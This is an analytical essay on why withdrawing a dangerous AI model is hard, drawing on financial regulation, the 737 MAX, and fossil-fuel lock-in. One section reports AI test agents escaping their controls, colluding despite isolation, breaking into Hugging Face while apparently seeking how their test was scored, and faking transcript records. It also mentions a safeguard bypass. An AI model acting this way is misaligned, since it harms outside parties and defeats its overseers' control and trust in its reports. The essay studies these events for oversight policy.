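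Even if Smith's reading is right, inspecting a model is different from stopping it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published a month after the amendment, still lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI safety law. Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (2026) reports that in August ministers floated a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. Such a ban could achieve a partial withdrawal, taking a model out of hospitals and power companies while leaving it available to the public.

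The United States has nothing equivalent for cloud or AI companies. It lists information technology among its 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, but belonging to a sector does not oblige a company to keep running or protect it from an order to stop. A 1962 law lets bank regulators examine outside companies that do certain work for banks. In 2019 Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked federal financial regulators to consider designating the leading cloud providers as systemically important, without success. The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk" label, which it gave Anthropic, excludes a provider, the opposite of what a critical-infrastructure designation does.

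### Continuity as a legal duty

Designating an AI provider as critical infrastructure could entrench a dangerous model because the rules aim to prevent interruptions. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) distinguishes rules about whether an AI system is trustworthy from rules about whether a service survives disruption. British financial regulators enforce the second kind by requiring each firm to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that it could accept. The firm must show it can stay within this limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

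Suppose a bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud and sets a 24-hour limit on any disruption to the screening, but would need 72 hours to replace the model with staff and older software. If a government withdrew the model at noon on Monday, the bank would be over its limit from noon on Tuesday until noon on Thursday. Its managers would have a legal reason to ask for a delay, and the financial regulator might support them. If several banks used the same model, the regulator might call the withdrawal a threat to financial stability.

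A misaligned model might not breach the limit. Shelby gives the example of a credit-scoring model that becomes less accurate as a bank's customers change. It answers every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no problem even as the model's decisions get worse. Shelby is concerned with errors, not with a model pursuing its own goals, but a bank that monitors only availability would miss both. He recommends that firms also define how wrong a model's answers can become before they treat the service as having failed, which would give a bank its own grounds for switching the model off.

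### Exit plans and rehearsals

The same example supports the opposite argument. If the bank practised until it could change over in 12 hours, the withdrawal would not breach its limit, and its managers would lose their best reason for delay. Resilience rules give banks a reason to practise. Olson's theory suggests they would otherwise neglect it, because much of the benefit of an orderly withdrawal goes to other people.

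DORA requires financial firms to have tested exit plans for outside technology that supports their critical functions, showing how they would move the work to another supplier or do it themselves. Shelby points out that AI supporting a financial service counts as technology under DORA, so these duties apply even though no specialist AI developer is on the EU's list. In Britain, designated companies must also plan for the orderly end of their own services. The European Commission has published voluntary contract terms to make it easier to switch cloud providers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

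Exit plans mostly suit a gradual change of supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That is sensible when a bank leaves a supplier over price. In an emergency withdrawal, the old supplier has to stop at once, so the bank needs a substitute that is already working and that the withdrawal order does not cover.

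The duty to keep a service running applies immediately, while building and testing a substitute takes months. Designation is therefore likely to make withdrawal harder at first, and easier later if firms prepare substitutes. Shelby suspects that many firms have not started, because the staff who check AI for fairness and accuracy rarely work with those who plan for disruption. An approved plan may also go unused, as happened with Credit Suisse.

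### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia showed how many organisations can depend on one supplier without planning to. Two automated processes that update the internet address of a widely used database interfered with each other and left the address blank, so programs could no longer find the database. Engineers restored the address in about three hours, but other Amazon services had failed in the meantime, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

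The fault disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity, as well as Lloyds Bank and the tax authority in Britain. Some of Amazon's worldwide functions depend on the Virginia site, so customers whose data sat in other regions could still lose service. A company may not know that it depends on a service until that service fails, and a list of who would suffer if an AI model stopped running could similarly leave people out.

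Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, asked the government why it had not already designated Amazon. The government did so almost nine months later. The EU published its list four weeks after the outage but had been preparing it for much of the year, so the outage probably had little to do with it. Both the government and the EU responded to banks' reliance on Amazon by supervising it more closely rather than ordering banks to move work elsewhere. Closer supervision should make Amazon more reliable, but it could also reassure customers who might otherwise have left.

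British regulators are still deciding who should pay for this supervision and are taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). The regime is therefore too new to show whether designating a provider makes its customers more or less willing to leave.

### Insurers that didn't want the label

American financial regulation provides an older test. The Dodd–Frank Act allowed a council of regulators to designate financial companies other than banks as systemically important. Designated companies came under Federal Reserve supervision, faced the prospect of stricter capital rules and had to write a living will. The council designated AIG and the lender GE Capital in July 2013, the insurer Prudential that September, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

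MetLife sued to remove the label, which suggests that the label's main effect was not the prospect of a rescue, since that would have led lenders to charge the company less. In March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation, partly because the council had not considered what it would cost MetLife or how likely the company was to get into trouble. MetLife's shares rose about 5% that day, apparently because investors thought the rules would cost the company more than any implied guarantee was worth.

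The council removed GE Capital's designation in June 2016 because the company had become less important. Its parent, General Electric, had sold most of the business, and GE Capital had shed more than half its assets and reduced its reliance on short-term borrowing. This is the best evidence that designation can reduce dependence, although General Electric also had commercial reasons to leave finance. AIG is a weaker example. It had roughly halved in size by the time it lost its designation in 2017, but most of the shrinking happened before 2013, as it sold businesses to repay its rescue. Prudential was the last to lose its designation, in October 2018.

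None of the four firms came close to failing while designated, so nobody knows whether the label would have made a rescue more likely. The government rescued AIG in 2008, before the designation existed, which shows that a firm can be rescued without it. Similarly, officials might refuse to switch off an AI model that hospitals and banks depended on, even if no one had designated it critical infrastructure.

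Unlike MetLife, all four cloud companies publicly welcomed their designation, which they received from Britain in July 2026. This was probably in part because the British designation covers only certain services, whereas the American label covered the whole company. An AI developer might welcome a similarly light regime, which would give it official recognition as essential with only a modest burden. A strict regime would give it a reason to follow GE Capital's example and make itself less essential, perhaps by helping customers keep a rival's model ready. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* describes a process for removing designations, which the Treasury could use to reward a developer for becoming easier to replace.

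## Who can judge the danger if the developer knows the system best?

An official deciding whether to withdraw an AI model needs to know how likely the model is to cause a disaster and how much harm a shutdown would do. The developer usually has the best information on both, and also the most to lose from a shutdown. Aircraft regulators have the same difficulty. The American regulator had worked with Boeing for years on the 737 MAX, and in March 2019 it was among the last in the world to ground the plane.

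### How a decision can lean without a bribe

Suppose again that a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and that switching the model off would cost 40. Suppose also that the true chance of disaster is 6%. Leaving the model on then costs 60 on average, so the official should switch it off. But the official doesn't know these figures and asks the developer. Its engineers honestly believe the chance is 5%. Its sales staff, who have been talking to worried customers, honestly put the cost of stopping at 55. The official compares

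0.05 × 1,000 = 50

with 55, and leaves the model on. Nobody lied and neither estimate was far out, but both errors favoured the developer.

The developer also holds the logs and test results, and chooses which to hand over. It can focus the discussion on whether engineers can fix a fault, when officials should ask whether the model should keep running while the engineers try. The few outsiders who understand the system have often worked for the developer or may want to work there.

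Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries want rules that raise their prices or keep out competitors, and that politicians supply those rules in return for votes and money. Later writers described subtler causes. The law professor James Kwak argued that regulators adopt the views of people they identify with, admire or meet often. Another law professor, Wendy Wagner, pointed out that companies can send a regulator more material than its staff can read.

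In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss require more than a lenient decision to establish capture. Anyone alleging it should say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The official in the example would not count as captured, because the developer was only being optimistic. But the decision was just as bad, so a regulator who is not captured under this standard can still leave a dangerous system running.

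### What the regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do much of their own certification work, because it can't employ enough specialists to do it all. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing first described MCAS as working at high speed and able to move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail part by 2.5 degrees, with a single sensor able to trigger it. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about this change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators later found that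 information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

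A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping. That December its own analysts estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

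China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia soon followed. On 12 March Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union did the same, while the FAA said its review had found "no systemic performance issues". Canada acted on 13 March, after seeing satellite data suggesting that the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States grounded the MAX a few hours later, citing the satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

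China's regulator had less information than the FAA when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. It acted because two new aircraft of that type had crashed soon after take-off within five months. It may have had other motives, since China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing aircraft. A regulator that acts this quickly will sometimes ground a safe aircraft, and people remember this case partly because the regulators that acted early were right.

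Independent judgment probably made more difference after the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded. European regulators normally accepted much of the FAA's work, but this time they reviewed the design and flew their own tests. They cleared the plane in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and got Boeing to agree to add a third source of sensor data later. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

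Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020. Manufacturers now have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, the FAA approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who pressure those employees face penalties. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers. It took back the job of issuing each new MAX's final safety certificate in 2019, but let Boeing issue some of them again in September 2025.

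By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Boeing's concealment is better described as deception than capture. The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash looks more like the result of an outlook it shared with Boeing, because by then the agency had its own alarming estimate of the risk and still trusted pilots to cope. But there is little proof that Boeing caused that decision.

### Six days at OpenAI

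In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI also invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models.

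OpenAI initially gave Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt two days on site, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected. By the end they had about 1,300. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

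The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. The investigators revised their account substantially after each return visit, so a report based on the first two days would have been much worse.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. According to Redwood Research, the agreed scope left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to repair them. An official considering a withdrawal would want to know all of this. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the incident. The question was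 reasonable, since many of the test's tasks were impossible, but it was also the one most likely to produce a reassuring answer.

The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either (OpenAI, 2026). That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside the company could test how the model behaved in other settings.

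METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their choices about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs a company's invitation has a reason to be tactful even without being asked.

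Knowing the system best did not make OpenAI a reliable judge of the danger either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had gained unauthorised control of an internal system on 26 June. OpenAI paused some tests in early July, dealt with the weakness it had found and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face arose from the tests that followed.

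### Using a model to investigate its own copies

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model.

Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors that the investigators missed for some time. It often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. The investigators didn't catch it lying but said they couldn't rule it out. The evidence was also partly unreliable, since agents had faked small parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

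The investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI. Another developer's model would not have been judging copies of itself, but it might have had similar faults, and OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's system access to confidential records. Checking a random sample by hand would help more, but it takes people and time.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can watch models in training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

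Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms METR obtained in October, after both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI announced four narrower agreements on 16 November. The details in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

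| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
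| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent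 organisation is suing OpenAI, criticises the company for setting different terms for each assessor in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they say.

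An earlier agreement between METR and Anthropic shows what better access can achieve. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because it used AI in its own research. METR published this conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious argument, but it would justify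 hiding the evidence precisely when the danger was greatest.

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company privately gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the company's estimate was to two.

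### What government testers can do

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, often before release. In 2025 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American center's predecessor. Anthropic, whose models are among those tested, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. That averages $200 million a year, so Anthropic may soon spend more on independent evaluation than either government does.

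Both bodies also need the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its agreements with them as voluntary. When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but the government had to rely on the company's word, and OpenAI was free to ignore the institute's findings.

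### When developers report against their own interest

Developers sometimes publish damaging facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that its models had broken into another company's systems, and Anthropic let METR examine its speed of development as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Both companies have also paused some of their work. Outsiders would know much less about the danger without such disclosures, and a developer that made them can fairly claim more trust than one that stayed silent.

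People seldom invent facts that hurt them, so an admission is good evidence that the event happened. It is weaker evidence of candour when the truth might have come out anyway. Here it might have, because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. Some admissions also advertise a product. A model that can break into a company's systems is alarming, but it may also impress investors.

A developer's admission can't show that it has disclosed everything. Suppose two developers each report three incidents, but one had three and the other had 30. They look equally honest to outsiders. According to ITPro, California's attorney general has alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, though no court has tested this allegation.

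An auditor with access to the full records could tell the two developers apart quickly. If the auditor picked two of the 30 incidents at random, the chance that the developer had disclosed both would be

3/30 × 2/29 ≈ 0.7%.

The auditor has to make the selection, however, and the incidents have to be in the records.

### What an independent judge would need

According to The Decoder, METR says investigators of a serious incident need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Developers would therefore have to preserve a dangerous model securely for testing. Investigators would also need this access to be in place before an emergency, because a withdrawal may have to happen within hours, and METR and Redwood Research published their findings more than six weeks after the attack ended.

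Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate. This matters because examiners who stay for years may come to share the company's outlook. Developers can also hire evaluators away or buy them. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

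Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. A public body could avoid much of this conflict of interest by charging every developer a levy and choosing the evaluators itself.

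METR can publish a warning about Anthropic, and Transluce can take its concerns to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither can stop a model. An official with that power would rarely have proof of danger in time and would usually have to act on partial evidence. A short halt needs less proof than a permanent one because it does less harm. If a week's halt would do 1 unit of harm, on the scale used earlier, and a disaster would do 1,000, then a 0.2% chance of disaster that week would make the average harm of leaving the model on 2 units, and the halt would be worthwhile. Officials would sometimes halt safe models, as some aviation regulators have grounded safe aircraft. The law could limit that damage by making each halt expire unless the official renews it with published reasons.

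## How did fossil-fuel companies delay their own decline?

Like AI developers, oil and coal companies have long understood the dangers of their products better than most officials, and have had the most to lose if governments acted. Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about global warming by 1977, yet fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Governments have tried to restrain the industry since about 1990, which has left a long record of how it resisted and of a few places where it lost.

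### What Exxon's scientists predicted

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every temperature forecast they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, and Exxon's own scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them. The average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as forecasts from universities and governments. Ten of the 16 (63%) matched the warming that followed. If forecasts from the same graph count as one, ten of 12 (83%) did.

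Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. In 2013, his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

Exxon published some of its research in scientific journals, including five of the 12 documents containing forecasts, but its executives told the public something different. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

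AI developers have behaved differently in public from fossil-fuel companies, and some of their executives warn of catastrophe, but they could still copy Exxon's method of stressing uncertainty. This tactic would be harder to expose, because experts disagree far more about the danger from AI than climate scientists in 2000 did about warming. A developer could delay a withdrawal by asking for another year of research, without saying anything false.

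### How carbon lock-in works

Even a fully informed public would have struggled to give up fossil fuels quickly. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that equipment, institutions and habits developed together around these fuels, and that each now makes the others harder to change. He calls this carbon lock-in.

Cars are one of his examples. In 1885 the petrol engine seemed less promising than steam or electricity because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a cheap by-product of making kerosene, and a few chance events helped, including a win in an 1895 race. Once petrol cars were ahead, mass production made them cheaper and more people bought them. Drivers paid fuel taxes, which governments spent on roads, and better roads made cars more useful. Universities began to train highway engineers, car workers formed a union, and people chose homes they could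 reach only by car.

If a government later wants fewer cars, no single change does much. If it only taxes petrol, people in distant suburbs still have no train to take, and if it only builds a railway, few people use it while driving is cheap. Money also flows to the established technology, because companies mostly invest their own profits and banks prefer to lend to proven businesses. Seto, Davis and colleagues write in *Carbon Lock-In* that energy systems are especially prone to lock-in because their infrastructure is expensive and lasts a long time.

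Unruh points out that governments usually protect the whole system rather than any one company. The United States, for example, kept building roads while it sued General Motors for breaking competition law. He also thinks lock-in only delays change, since electric light eventually replaced gas light. His account is a narrative without measurements, so it can't predict how long a delay will last.

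A similar lock-in may be forming as firms reorganise their work around AI and staff get used to it. But most firms can still switch models, so they are becoming locked into AI in general more than into any particular model. By Unruh's reasoning, a government might readily withdraw one company's model while protecting the industry.

### A fight between owners

In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Colgan, Green and Hale (2021) see climate change mainly as a fight between people who own things that climate policy would make worthless, such as oil fields and coal plants, and people who own things that climate change would destroy, such as beach houses and fisheries. They count workers' skills as assets too, so a miner is on the same side as the mine's owner. Scholars had long treated climate change as a problem between countries, each of which would rather let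 the others cut emissions.

Assets bring political power because their owners can spend money on lobbying and governments hesitate to damage a large industry. A policy that favours one group therefore makes that group stronger in the next dispute. Stranded assets are investments that lose their value early because policy, technology or demand has changed. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could leave the fossil-fuel industry with $4 trillion of them. By comparison, the five largest private oil companies were spending a tiny amount on climate lobbying, at more than $200 million a year.

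Owners fight the decline of fossil fuels harder when they can't easily get out of the business. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly, but Saudi Arabia can't exchange its oil fields for something else. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people, the coal mine and power plants employ 8,000, and most other residents depend on them indirectly. Owners can also change sides, as some carmakers did once they expected to profit from electric cars.

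The theory explains why the industry had a head start. Its owners knew what they would lose, while owners of coastal property took years to notice the threat. Green, in *Existential Politics*, argues that owners of clean-energy assets are still fewer and politically weaker. They do have some influence, however. *Who Governs Climate Change* finds that members of Congress from districts with more carbon-intensive firms were less likely to support a major climate bill in 2009, and those from districts with more clean-technology firms were more likely to. The bill passed the House but not the Senate.

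### Opponents on the left and the right

The coal industry had allies in rival parties, which the political scientist Matto Mildenberger calls "double representation" in his book *Carbon Captured*. Polluting companies usually had influence in the main party of the right, and their workers' unions had influence in the main party of the left. Voters could therefore change the government without removing the industry's allies from power.

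Chicago Policy Review's *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action* (2021) describes how companies and unions opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. A business group that included oil companies spent $13 million on a campaign against it. The United Mine Workers and coal companies also opposed it, and the main American union federation feared competition from developing countries, which the treaty did not require to cut emissions. In the summer of 1997, the Senate voted unanimously against joining any treaty with that exemption. President Clinton had considered smaller cuts, partly to soften opposition from companies and unions.

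AI has some union support, since construction unions in Virginia backed tax breaks for data centres. But AI could replace members of many other unions, whereas climate policy threatened workers in only a few industries. Left-wing parties may therefore have more reason to restrain AI than they had to restrain coal.

### How utilities won after the laws had passed

Many American states began requiring electricity companies to use more renewable power in the late 1990s. The political scientist Leah Stokes studied four states where clean-energy policy later stalled or was reversed: Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Her explanation starts with what she calls the "fog of enactment". Energy laws are so technical that legislators and companies often can't predict their effects. The Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"*, a review of her book, explains that utilities organised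 across state lines to oppose the laws after seeing their effects in the first states to adopt them.

Fossil-fuel companies' methods included lobbying, lawsuits, obstructing the implementation of laws, backing friendly candidates and faking grassroots support (Stokes 2021, *Short Circuiting Policy Book Talk*). In New Orleans, a contractor for the utility Entergy hired actors to speak in favor of a gas plant at public meetings. In Texas, the industry got vaguer wording into a 2005 law to expand solar power, then argued that the law's solar target wasn't binding. UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* reports that solar power there took another decade to recover. Congress called for limits on mercury pollution in 1990, but utilities delayed them until 2011 with lawsuits.

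In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, trying a good reform makes it harder to reverse because it reveals who gains. But in these states, the losers worked out how they were affected faster than the winners did, and they were better organised.

Stokes's four states show how utilities can win, but not how often. The Breakthrough Institute also finds her account too simple. Some utilities supported clean-energy standards that would help their struggling nuclear plants. Others opposed generous payments to homeowners with solar panels, and such payments can raise poorer customers' bills. Texas became one of the country's leading producers of renewable energy despite the setback to solar.

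A law that let officials withdraw dangerous AI models could face the same problem. Developers might accept it while nobody knew which models it would affect, then dispute the definition of "dangerous", delay the detailed rules and sue the first time an official used it.

### How Britain gave up coal

Britain opened the world's first coal-fired power station in 1882 and closed its last, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, on 30 September 2024 (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*, 2024). Coal's share of British electricity fell from 39% in 2012 to 2% in 2020 (Argus Media, *UK’s last coal-fired power plant Ratcliffe shuts*, 2024).

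Britain had substitutes ready. Its gas-fired power stations could run for more hours, and companies were building wind farms with government support. A carbon price then made coal more expensive than gas. The government introduced its own charge on power stations' emissions in 2013, on top of the European Union's, and raised it to about £18 a tonne in 2015. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a modern gas plant about 0.4, so the charge added

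£18 × (0.9 − 0.4) = £9

to coal's disadvantage, when a megawatt-hour sold for around £40. Coal's share of electricity fell by more than half between 2015 and 2016. Gas also became cheaper at that time, and European pollution rules had already closed several old coal plants, so the carbon price can't take all the credit.

There were also few miners left to object. Britain had more than a million in 1920 and nearly 200,000 when they went on strike in 1984. The government defeated the strike and closed most of the mines over the next decade, for reasons unrelated to climate change. The last deep coal mine shut in December 2015, a month after ministers announced the end of coal power. Ratcliffe had 170 employees at the end, and its last delivery of coal came from a port (Brinded, 2024, *Last UK coal power station closes*). E3G's *Last UK coal power station closes* credits agreement between the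 parties. Such agreement is easier to reach when neither party has many coal workers to defend.

Ratcliffe was 57 years old and had long since paid for itself, and its owner had almost nine years' notice. Germany, which had younger plants and more miners, agreed to pay its coal companies. Even the British government paid several coal plants to stay on standby in the winter of 2022–23, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas scarce. The coal lobby was weak by then, but officials kept the plants because they doubted the gas supply.

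### How AI compares

| | Fossil fuels | AI | Likely effect on resistance to withdrawing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life of equipment | About 40 years for a power station | About five years for chips, decades for buildings | Shorter but more intense |
| Workers | Once hundreds of thousands of miners | Few in data centres, many in construction | Weaker |
| Substitutes | Expensive for decades, now often cheaper | Good for one model, poor for a whole class | Weak for one model, strong for a class |
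| Visibility of harm | Smoke is visible, but warming is gradual | Some incidents are visible, but the worst danger is a forecast | Stronger until a serious accident |
| Speed of growth | More than a century | A few years | Habits are newer, but officials have had less time to prepare |
| Rival investors | Wind and solar companies, weak at first | Other developers, if only one model goes | Weak for one model, strong for a class |

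When a government withdraws a single AI model, the most important difference from fossil fuels is probably that the developer already has wealthy competitors, whereas solar companies were tiny in 1990. If the order covered every leading model, the developers would all be on the same side. The companies that gained would be a scattered group, such as sellers of older software and temporary staffing firms.

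AI also lacks a clear counterpart to the owner of a beach house. A misaligned system might damage almost anything, so most asset owners have something at risk, but few have a particular reason to organise. An investor with shares in both an AI developer and a hospital chain may not know which to protect.

### Five years against forty

Suppose a power station and a batch of AI chips each cost $1 billion. The power station's owner recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, at $25 million a year, and the chips' owner recovers it evenly over five years, at $200 million a year. The table shows how much each owner would lose if a government shut the equipment down.

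| Years in use | Cost not yet recovered: power station | Cost not yet recovered: chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $950 million | $600 million |
| 5 | $875 million | $0 |
| 20 | $500 million | Replaced long before |

A company that owns AI chips has a reason to defend them for five years at most. A government could bar companies from installing new chips for a given purpose, let them use their existing chips until they wear out, and complete the phase-out in about five years without stranding any assets. The same approach would take 40 years with power stations.

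But each year of delay saves the chips' owner $200 million, eight times what it saves the power station's owner. If both receive the order after two years and a lawsuit delays it for another three, the chips' owner recovers its full investment, while the power station's owner is still $875 million short. A fight as long as the one over mercury would last longer than four generations of chips.

Owners who keep buying chips also keep renewing their stake. If a company buys the same number every year, a fifth of its chips are less than a year old. If its purchases double every year, the share is

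16 ÷ (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1) ≈ 52%.

A fast-growing industry always has a lot of new equipment to lose. Its owners also hope to profit from chips they haven't bought yet, so they may keep resisting after their current chips wear out. This matters mainly when a government withdraws a whole class of models, because otherwise the chips can run other models.

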